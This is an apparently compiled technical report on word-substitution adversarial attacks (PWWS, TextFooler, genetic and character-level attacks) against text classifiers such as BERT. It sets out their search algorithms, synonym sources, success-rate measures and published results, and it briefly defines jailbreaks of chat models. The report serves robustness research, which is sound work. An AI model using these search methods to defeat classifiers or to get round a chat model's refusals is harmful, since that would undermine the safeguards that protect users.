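# TextAttack and word-substitution attacks (PWWS, TextFooler) as tests of language model robustness

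## Adversarial examples in text: terms and measures

A word-substitution attack is a search for word replacements, usually synonyms, that change a language model's output while a human reader would still give the text the same label. Researchers use these attacks to test robustness, which is how well a model stays accurate when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives an example from a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The model switches its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" becomes "films", although the review is negative in both versions.

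Two attacks from 2019, TextFooler and PWWS, set the pattern for much of the later work. *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022) describes PWWS as a saliency ranking of word positions combined with synonym swaps. TextAttack, a software framework from 2020, put these and many other attacks into a shared set of terms. Researchers have since applied the method to large language models, including chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

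### From pixels to words

The idea came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term adversarial example: an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs on it although the correct answer has not changed. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output that label:

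$$\min \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within their legal range. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable, but it fell to zero with adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

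Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper recipe. The gradient of the model's error $J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the error grow. Their method moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y$ is the correct label. They showed that an $\epsilon$ the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to change an image classifier's predicted label. They explain this by the small changes adding up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is many thousands of pixels. The image definition has barely changed since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small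 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy that the network mislabels.

Very little of what works on images carries over to text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. A 20-word review has twenty places to substitute a word, and no word lies a 255th of the way from "good" to "bad". The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) names two resulting problems. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts, and a discrete input has no gradient to follow. Language models do turn each word into a list of numbers, and a gradient exists with respect to those numbers, but a slightly shifted list usually matches no word. A small step in that numerical space may also produce a change that readers notice.

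The other difficulty is that readers generally notice even one changed word or character, as Michel, Li and colleagues point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. The number of changed words also doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. "He's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial" differ by one word but mean opposite things, so a translation model is right to translate them differently.

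Researchers working on text therefore gave up on changes too small to see and asked for changes that leave the meaning alone. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced TextFooler, write the requirement for an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ as

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the model's prediction and Sim a score for similarity. The symbol $\epsilon$ has changed roles: it was a ceiling on how far a pixel may move, and it is now a floor on how similar two texts must be. Anyone can check the left-hand condition by running the model. The right-hand one depends on a similarity score that is itself the output of an imperfect model.

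Morris and colleagues generalise the scheme into a goal function, which tests whether the attack has succeeded, and a set of constraints that the altered text must meet. They also show that texts with the same meaning can have different correct labels. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. In this report, an altered text is valid if it actually keeps the property the task requires it to keep. Researchers came to dispute whether the published attacks produced valid texts.

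### The models under attack

The target model is the model under attack. At first it was nearly always a text classifier, which takes a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, for example 0.97 for "positive" and 0.03 for "negative". The classifier's prediction is the label with the highest probability.

The best-known target is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google trained in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). In pre-training, they hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of unlabelled text, 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion of English Wikipedia, and trained the network to recover them from the context on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another. In fine-tuning, they added an output layer that turns the network's summary of a text into label probabilities, then adjusted all the weights on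 labelled examples of a single task. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any result in the paper. "BERT" in a table of attack results therefore refers to a separate model for each dataset, and a rate measured on the film-review model may not hold for the one that sorts news.

A chat model writes its answer token by token, and its developers have trained it further to follow instructions but refuse some, such as a request for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes such a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

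Most of the terms used for classifiers also apply to chat models, with two differences. First, a classifier's output either matches the dataset label or does not, but a chat model's reply is free text, so a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to decide whether it counts as harmful compliance. Second, a reworded request has to ask for the same harmful help, rather than keep the same label, because a model that answers a harmless question has not failed. Researchers also use chat models as classifiers by asking for a label in the prompt, and the classifier definitions then apply unchanged.

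### What the attacker can observe

An attack's search method depends on its access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Michel and colleagues use a single gradient calculation to estimate how much every possible replacement at every position would raise the model's error.

A black-box attacker can only send texts to the model and read its output. In a score-based attack, that output includes the model's probabilities. TextFooler is a score-based attack, since Jin and colleagues assume the attacker sees only predictions and their confidence scores, with no knowledge of the model's architecture, weights or training data. The attacker can use these scores to identify helpful swaps before the label changes. For example, if a swap lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.81, the label is still "positive", but the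 attacker knows the swap helped and can build on it. In a hard-label attack, the model returns only the label, so the attacker would see "positive" both before and after that swap and learn nothing until the label flips.

Two results can therefore differ because the attackers had different information, with no difference at all in how fragile the models were.

### Where the synonyms come from

An attack needs a source of candidate words and some check on the text that results.

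The oldest source is WordNet, an English dictionary database that links words to sets of synonyms, one set for each sense (Miller 1995, *WordNet*). A successor, Open English Wordnet, lists 120,564 such sets. People compiled the sets, so the entries are mostly real synonyms, but a word with several senses belongs to several sets. An attack that ignores the sense in use can take a replacement from the wrong set, for example by changing a film's "thrilling plot" to "thrilling patch".

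Word embeddings are the automatic alternative. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that a program learns from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two word vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can also be similar. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, and two of them are "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack that replaced "expensive" with either word could reverse the meaning of a review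 and then count the model's correct response as an error.

Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts word embeddings that have already been trained. One term in the objective pushes known antonyms apart until they are at least at right angles, another pulls known synonyms together, and a third keeps each word near its original neighbours to preserve the rest of the learned structure. They used lists of 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

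Counter-fitting greatly improves the lists of nearest neighbours, but some of the new neighbours are still not synonyms. The verb "afford" is listed as a neighbour of an adjective, and the neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning, counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. The best embeddings tested reached 0.74, compared with 0.78 for the average individual annotator. TextFooler draws its candidates from these counter-fitted vectors.

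Good synonyms can still make a bad sentence, so some attacks also compare the whole text before and after the substitutions. TextFooler does this with the sentence encoder from *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which turns a sentence of any length into a vector of 512 numbers. The encoder's similarity scores correlate at 0.782 with human ratings on the test part of a standard benchmark, which accounts for about 61% of the variation in those ratings. This makes it a fairly loose filter for single sentences, and attacks search for the sentences it wrongly accepts.

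The meaning of a similarity threshold also depends on the formula used. Cer and colleagues score similarity by the angle between two sentence vectors, while TextFooler uses the cosine of that angle. Vectors 60 degrees apart score 0.67 on the angular scale and 0.5 on the cosine scale, so a minimum of 0.6 would accept the pair under the first formula and reject it under the second.

### Counting successes

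For example, a classifier might label 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. The attack skips the 100 that the model already gets wrong and runs on the other 900. If it causes the model to mislabel 810 of them, 90 remain correct.

After-attack accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. For example, if a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs and an attack on those 900 succeeds on 810, the attack success rate is 90% (810 of 900) and the after-attack accuracy is 9% (90 of 1,000). After-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09).

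Some authors divide the flips by all 1,000 inputs, which gives 81% for the same experiment. The gap widens as the model gets worse, as a comparison with a second, weaker hypothetical model shows.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack, of 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
| Flipped by the attack | 810 | 540 |
| After-attack accuracy | 9% | 6% |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 90% |
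| Flips divided by all inputs | 81% | 54% |

In the bottom row, the weaker model looks much more robust only because it gave fewer correct answers for the attack to turn into errors.

A single paper can use both denominators. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) first defines attack success rate with a formula that divides by the whole test set, then gives a second definition that divides by the initially correct inputs. Its results use the second. In its test of TextFooler on BERT, the model got 48 of 100 inputs right and the attack flipped 45 of them. The reported success rate is 93.75%, but the first formula would have given 45%. The task had two labels, so 48% accuracy is about what random guessing would achieve, and it is hard to say what robustness would mean for a model at that level. Readers cannot see this problem when a success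 rate is printed without the original accuracy.

For jailbreaks, the denominator of the attack success rate is a set of harmful requests, and a similar question arises about how to count requests that the model would have answered without an attack. Counting them as successes overstates the attack's effect.

Perturbation rate is the share of words an attack changes, so changing three words in a 20-word review gives a rate of 15%. Gidatkar and colleagues average it over successful attacks only. An attack that stops early on difficult inputs can therefore have a lower average rate than one that continues and succeeds on some of them by changing many words.

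Query count is the number of times the attack runs the target model. Ranking the words of a 200-word review by deleting each in turn takes 200 queries, before the attacker has tried any synonyms. The count matters to someone attacking a paid online service, but may not matter to a tester who runs the model locally.

An altered input transfers when it also fools a model other than the one it was made for. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six digit classifiers and found error rates of 2% to 87% on the second model, depending on the pair. For text, Jin and colleagues took altered film reviews that had fooled one of three classifiers and ran them on the other two, which still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly, so most of the alterations exploited a weakness particular to one model.

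## 2016–2018: From gradients and misspellings to a search over synonyms

Researchers were already studying attacks on simple spam filters in 2004 and 2005. Early attacks on neural text classifiers borrowed the use of gradients from attacks on image classifiers. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that reads a film review word by word and labels it positive or negative. The network represents each word as 128 numbers, and the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number would make the current label less probable. The attack replaces a word with the one in the model's 10,000-word dictionary that comes closest to changing the numbers in those directions, then repeats this for other words until the label changes.

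The attack changed the model's label for all 2,000 training reviews, replacing about 9 words of 71 on average. This 100% rate is less impressive than it looks, because the attack could swap any number of words and the new words didn't have to resemble the old ones. In "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", for example, it replaced "I" with "Excellent". Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

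Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, used the gradient to decide which words to attack first. They limited replacements to synonyms, typing errors that happen to be real words (a spell checker would catch the others), and words that suggest the review's own label within its film genre but the opposite label across films in general. The attack could also delete or insert adverbs. It changed the model's label on 91% of film reviews, or 43% without the genre words. Some of these changes altered the meaning, as in a published example where "a real winner" became "a real whiner".

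Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, aimed mainly at models that read characters instead of words. Such a model represents a character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that letter's position, so changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ means moving the 1. If $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word and $J$ is the model's error, the estimated growth in error from the change is

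$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

One run of the model and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every letter at every position. Without gradients, an attacker would have to run the model once for each possible change. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the few best altered texts at each step and tries further changes to each.

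HotFlip made a classifier that sorts news into four topics mislabel more than 90% of the texts with at least 90% confidence. Changing one letter was sometimes enough. When "mood" was spelled "mooP", the classifier moved a story about Soweto's 100th birthday from World to Sci/Tech. The changes affected people much less, lowering the median accuracy of crowd workers from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words. They required the original word and its replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they ruled out function words such as "the". With one or two swaps per sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences the model had classified correctly. The gradient quickly finds words that would hurt the model, but this helps little if few of them are acceptable synonyms.

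All three attacks also need the model's weights, which a company selling text analysis as an online service doesn't release. Papernot and colleagues pointed to the possibility of training a substitute model and attacking that, in the hope that the altered texts would also fool the original, but they did not try this on text.

### Misspelling the words that matter

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, did without gradients. Their attack, DeepWordBug, is score-based. It starts by measuring word importance, which is how much the model's score changes when the attacker deletes or masks a word. One version replaces each word in turn with the marker that the model uses for unknown words:

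$$C(x_i) = F_y(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F_y(x_1, \dots, \text{unknown}, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $F_y$ is the model's score for its current label. The attack then misspells the highest-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. A word-level model has a fixed dictionary and treats everything outside it as the same unknown word, so it cannot recognize "terrble" as "terrible" the way a reader can.

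The attack's effect depended mostly on which words it changed. On Amazon product reviews, a word-level model had an accuracy of 95.5%. With 30 one-letter substitutions per review, accuracy fell to 93.9% when the attack chose words at random, to 86.9% when it ranked them by the size of the gradient, which requires the model's weights, and to 40.7% when it ranked them by the formula above. The gradient probably did worse than the formula because it describes the effect of small changes, and turning a word into an unknown one is a large change.

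However, these reviews average 83 words, so making 30 edits meant misspelling more than a third of the words in an average review. Gao and colleagues argued that people can read such text, and cited research in which jumbled words slowed readers by about 11%, but they reported no reading test of their own.

They did test a defence, by running an automatic spelling corrector before a news classifier whose normal accuracy was 88.5%.

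| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

An off-the-shelf spelling corrector undid most of the damage from single-letter edits. It did badly when two letters were missing, though a human reader may also struggle with some of those words.

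*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixed misspellings with synonyms. Its white-box version ranks words by gradient, while its black-box version ranks sentences first, then ranks the words in each by deleting them one at a time. For each important word it tries five changes: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a lookalike ("0" for "o") or a neighbour on the keyboard, and replacing the whole word with a near neighbour in an embedding. It keeps whichever change lowers the model's confidence most. The attack fails if the text's similarity to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, falls to 0.8 or below.

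Li and colleagues ran the black-box version on commercial services. On film reviews, it succeeded every time against sentiment analysis from Amazon, changing 1.2% of the words, and Microsoft, changing 5.7%. It succeeded 70% of the time against Google's. Crowd workers correctly labelled 95.5% of 500 original texts and 94.9% of 500 altered ones, so the changes hardly affected human judgement in this sample.

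Microsoft's spell checker also weakened TextBugger, cutting its success rate on film reviews from between 70% and 100% to between 21% and 32% on the five systems tested. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which were also the changes that crowd workers found hardest to spot. Li and colleagues noted that an attacker could use more of these replacements.

Li and colleagues took TextBugger's replacement words from ordinary GloVe embeddings, which do not reliably give synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues had already shown that GloVe places "cheaper" among the nearest neighbours of "expensive", but Li and colleagues claimed that the embeddings guaranteed a similar meaning.

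Misspellings remained a threat after 2018. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) recommends putting a trained word recogniser in front of the classifier, but reports that the most accurate recognisers are not always the most robust. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) argues that character-level attacks are still hard to defend against. Spell checkers do not catch synonym substitutions, however, because the synonyms are spelled correctly.

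### The genetic attack

A few months before TextBugger, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) built an attack entirely on synonyms in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. The attack is score-based and searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, favours those that come closest to fooling the model, and combines them into new ones.

Its basic operation is a mutation, which changes one word:

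1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Take the word's eight nearest neighbours and discard any that lie further away than a distance of 0.5.
3. Put each remaining neighbour into the sentence, score the result with a language model that estimates how well the word fits its context, and keep the best four.
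4. Run the target model on those four texts and keep the one with the highest probability for the label the attacker wants.

The attack applies this mutation to the original text 60 times to create the first generation. The fitness of a text $x_i$ is $f_t(x_i)$, the probability the target model gives to the wanted label $t$. For a negative review, $t$ is "positive". If the model labels the fittest text $t$, the attack has succeeded and stops.

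Otherwise, the fittest text passes unchanged into the next generation and the attack breeds 59 more. It draws two parents for each, and the chance of drawing a given text is proportional to its fitness:

$$p_i = \frac{f_t(x_i)}{\sum_j f_t(x_j)}$$

Crossover then builds a child by taking the word at each position from either parent with equal probability. This works because the attack replaces words one for one, so both parents have the same length. For example, if one parent has "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other has "terrible acting, horrific plot", the child may have "horrific acting, horrific plot". The attack mutates the child once more and adds it to the new generation. It fails if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations, or if it would have to change more than a set share of the words.

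The attack only compares the model's output probabilities for complete texts, so it doesn't require a gradient. An online service that returns confidence scores supplies those probabilities.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. The first was sentiment analysis on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, which they cut to 100 words. The target model was a recurrent network with 90% accuracy. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the model had classified correctly, which implies an after-attack accuracy of about 3%, and it changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and "kids" to "youngsters", and made two other changes. The model's prediction went from negative with 78% confidence to positive with 60% confidence.

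The second task was SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in which the model classifies whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the hypothesis, and the goal was to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. It succeeded on 70% of 500 examples and changed 23% of the words, or about two words in an average nine-word hypothesis.

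These rates are far higher than HotFlip's 2% for whole words, but the two attacks worked under very different limits. HotFlip made one or two swaps in a short sentence, under a strict similarity threshold, while the genetic attack could make up to 20 swaps on IMDB.

Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. The paper's abstract gives this as 92.3% of the examples, which is a different quantity. There is no comparable figure for unaltered reviews, so it is hard to tell how many of the mismatches the attack caused. The volunteers also rated how similar each altered text was to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, but the middle of the scale is 2.5, so the volunteers evidently noticed the changes. Nobody checked the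 labels of the altered SNLI pairs. Morris and colleagues later had people rate the attack's outputs again, with less favourable results.

Alzantot and colleagues also added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data. The retrained model classified those reviews almost perfectly but was no more robust on the test set. The researchers took this as a sign of how varied the attack's outputs are. The 1,000 examples may also have been too few next to 25,000 ordinary ones.

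The attack is slow because it queries the target model many times. Each mutation takes up to four queries, so the first generation uses up to 240. Every later generation uses 60 queries to measure fitness and up to 236 to mutate the children. Over 20 generations, the total is about 6,000 queries for one text, whereas DeepWordBug uses roughly one per word. The language model also has to score the candidates. On a single graphics processor, a successful attack took an average of 43.5 seconds for a film review and 5 seconds for an SNLI pair, so 1,000 successes on film reviews would take about 12 hours.

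Even 6,000 queries cover almost none of the possibilities. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the permitted variants of IMDB reviews under a slightly modified version of the same substitution rules and found a median of $10^{31}$ per review. A successful combination may therefore still exist when the genetic attack fails on a text. Jia and colleagues also point out that the attack looks up neighbours and language-model scores for the text after earlier changes, so one swap can allow or forbid another. A word replaced twice could drift far from its original meaning. The version in *TextAttack* (2020) does not modify the same word again.

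It is less clear that the attack needed a population. As a baseline, Alzantot and colleagues applied the same mutation greedily to a single text, one change at a time. This succeeded on only 52% of the film reviews and changed 19% of the words, which they took as support for the genetic algorithm. But the baseline picked its words at random, and in the experiments with DeepWordBug and TextBugger, edits to random words barely affected the models. A greedy search that attacked the most important words first might have done much better. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared greedy and population-based searches over the same set of substitutions.

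## 2019: PWWS, which ranks words by saliency and by their best synonym

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, is a greedy black-box attack on text classifiers that Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) presented in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It tries every synonym of every word in a text and keeps the one for each word that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It then ranks the words by their saliency and by the effect of their best synonym, and replaces them in that order until the label changes. Ren, Deng and colleagues wanted altered texts with no misspellings, no new grammatical errors and little change in meaning. They left DeepWordBug out of their comparisons because a spell checker can undo its edits.

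### Candidates from WordNet and from other classes

For each word, PWWS collects all the synonyms that WordNet lists for every sense of the word. It has no similarity threshold and no limit on how many words it may replace.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, note that such an attack may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". They examined 4,140 news stories that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier, using an automatic tool to guess the sense of each original word. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% matched that sense, 75.4% matched a different sense of the word, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word. The tool makes mistakes, so these shares are approximate, but the examples that Ren and colleagues printed also use synonyms for the wrong sense. A "police chief" becomes a "police headman",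 "car boot sale" becomes "Railroad rush sale", and "My Little Pony" becomes "My Little Jigger".

The search probably makes this worse. It keeps whichever candidate lowers the model's confidence most, and a word that doesn't fit the sentence is more likely to do that than a real synonym.

PWWS has a separate rule for named entities, such as people, places and organisations. It adds one candidate replacement, the most frequent entity of the same type associated with the other classes. For example, it could replace a city in a World story with a city that is common in Sports stories. TextAttack leaves this rule out of its version of PWWS because the attacker would need a collection of labelled texts as well as the target model's output.

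### How PWWS orders the replacements

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ of a text $x$. For the $i$-th word, PWWS tries each candidate and keeps the one that lowers this probability most. If $x_i^*$ is the text with that replacement, the fall is

$$\Delta P_i^* = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_i^*)$$

PWWS also measures each word's saliency $S_i$, which is the fall in the same probability when the unknown-word marker replaces the word. DeepWordBug ranked words by this score alone, whereas PWWS combines it with the effect of the best available replacement. A word may strongly affect the model's prediction but have no useful synonym, so attacking it early would waste a change.

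To combine the two numbers, PWWS passes the saliencies through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each weight by the fall from the best replacement:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The word with the highest $H$ goes first. Here is an invented example with three words.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
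|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency $S$ | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Fall from the best replacement $\Delta P^*$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Softmax weight | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Score $H$ | 0.019 | 0.080 | 0.029 |

PWWS replaces word 2 first, then word 3, then word 1. If the model has two labels and initially gives the correct one a probability of 0.70, the first replacement lowers that to 0.45, which changes the prediction, and the attack stops.

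Saliency had almost no influence on this order. Sorting by $\Delta P^*$ alone would give the same order, because word 1 is fifteen times as salient as word 3 but its weight is only about a third larger. Multiplying $\Delta P^*$ by the raw saliencies would have put word 1 ahead of word 3.

The softmax gives words nearly equal weights because the saliencies are so small. The ratio between two words' weights is $e^{S_i - S_j}$, and it can't exceed $e$, or about 2.72, because the difference between two saliencies in the same text is a difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1. If one word's best replacement lowers the correct label's probability three times as much as another's, PWWS always replaces that word first, however salient the other is. In practice the ratio is usually closer to 1, since masking one word of a long review usually changes the probability very little. A saliency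 difference of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 1.11.

### Replacements chosen in isolation

PWWS uses the original text to choose every substitute and set the order of replacements. It then makes the replacements one at a time, checking the model's label after each, and never revises or undoes a choice. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

This ignores interactions between words. Suppose a reviewer calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and the model is 95% confident that the review is negative. Replacing either word alone might lower this to 93%, because the other word still indicates a negative review, while replacing both might lower it to 45%. PWWS would measure a drop of only two percentage points for each word and rank both low. It could still succeed, but it might change many other words first.

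The version of PWWS tested in *Searching for a Search Method* partly corrects for this. It keeps the fixed order but chooses each substitute again using the text with the earlier replacements in place.

Trying every candidate also takes many queries. For a text of $n$ words with an average of $T$ candidates each, PWWS needs one query for the original text, $n$ for the saliencies and $nT$ for the candidates, plus up to one for each replacement it makes. A 200-word review with five candidates per word would take 1,201 queries before the first replacement. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, found that PWWS averaged 1,584 queries per IMDB review against BERT and 1,429 against a recurrent network. Their reviews averaged 215 words, so PWWS used about seven queries per word.

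An ordinary greedy search tests every possible replacement again after each change, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. PWWS avoids this, which helps on long texts. On Yelp reviews, with BERT as the target and WordNet as the source of synonyms, *Searching for a Search Method* reports these results:

| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, testing everything again after each change | 63.2% | 1,480 |
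| PWWS order | 58.2% | 395 |
| Order by masking alone | 55.3% | 232 |
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 |

But PWWS saved no queries on short film reviews, where it used 71 and the ordinary greedy search used 69. It used more queries than the greedy search in 8 of the study's 15 experiments, and its success rate was 2.5% lower on average. The researchers questioned whether PWWS was worth using, since it was less successful than the greedy search and slower than ranking by masking alone.

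### What the attack did to six classifiers

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on three datasets: IMDB film reviews, AG's News, which has four topics, and Yahoo! Answers, which has ten. The target models were recurrent networks (LSTMs) and convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words or characters. For each model, they generated 2,000 altered texts with PWWS and with each of four simpler attacks, all using WordNet synonyms:

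- The random attack replaces words with synonyms chosen at random.
- The gradient attack uses the model's gradient to estimate which synonym will do most damage.
- The text-order attack uses the best synonym for each word and works from the start of the text to the end.
- The saliency-order attack also uses the best synonym, but starts with the most salient word.

The table gives each model's accuracy before the attack and after it.

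| Dataset and model | Before | PWWS | Saliency order | Text order | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 9.64% | 10.00% | 37.43% | 45.36% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.93% | 3.57% | 14.57% | 37.79% |
| AG's News, character CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 62.45% | 58.50% | 72.14% | 67.80% |
| AG's News, word CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 59.70% | 60.70% | 73.63% | 74.13% |
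| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 73.80% | 74.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 66.67% | 69.15% | 80.10% | 82.09% |

PWWS reduced accuracy the most in every row, but its effect depended heavily on the task. The figures imply an attack success rate of about 94% for the word CNN on IMDB but only 37% for the same model on AG's News. Ren and colleagues noted that the attack was weaker on tasks with more than two labels.

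Most of PWWS's advantage over random synonym substitution came from choosing the best synonym for each word. On IMDB, random synonyms reduced the word CNN's accuracy to 45.36%, while the best synonyms, substituted from left to right, reduced it to 10.00%. Substituting them in the PWWS order lowered accuracy by another 4.5 points. Ordering words by saliency alone was more effective than working from left to right on three models, less effective on two and equally effective on one.

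Ren and colleagues did not test an attack that orders words by $\Delta P^*$ alone, so their results can't show whether saliency contributes anything to PWWS. The near-flat softmax suggests that saliency contributes little.

The order has a clearer effect on how many words the attack changes. On the IMDB word CNN, PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words, compared with 15.06% in text order and 14.38% in saliency order. Maheshwary and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked BERT on IMDB with the same set of permitted replacements. A random order succeeded on 90.5% of reviews, compared with 97.5% for PWWS, but it changed 13.3% of the words instead of 5.2%.

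PWWS changed far more of the text on the other datasets, replacing 17% to 19% of the words on AG's News and 25% to 35% on Yahoo! Answers. Replacing a third of a text's words is hard to call a small change. In the one Yahoo! Answers example that Ren and colleagues printed, the attack had very little confidence to overcome. The model's confidence was 10.04% in the original topic and 10.01% in the new one, and an even split between ten topics would give each 10%.

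These rates also depend on what counts as an acceptable replacement. On Yelp reviews, Maheshwary and colleagues measured a 93.8% success rate for PWWS against BERT, requiring only that a replacement have the same part of speech. *Searching for a Search Method* reported its 58.2% for BERT on Yelp too, but it also required the altered text to meet a strict minimum similarity to the original. The two studies trained their own models and may have used different reviews, but the extra requirement probably explains most of the gap.

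To test transfer, Ren and colleagues took reviews altered to fool the word CNN and gave them to three other IMDB models. At its usual replacement rate, PWWS transferred slightly less well than the other attacks to two of these models. When every attack had to replace 10% of the words, PWWS transferred best. The extra replacements helped the altered texts fool other models, which is unsurprising because an attack that stops as soon as the label changes has only just fooled the first model. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier on PWWS examples and reported that it became more robust.

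### Six crowd workers

To test whether people would notice the changes, Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw a mix of original and altered texts, 100 of each kind for each of three models. They labelled each text and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

| Texts | Model accuracy, original → altered | Human accuracy, original → altered | Suspicion score, original → altered |
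|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 99% → 22% | 98% → 93% | 1.80 → 2.50 |
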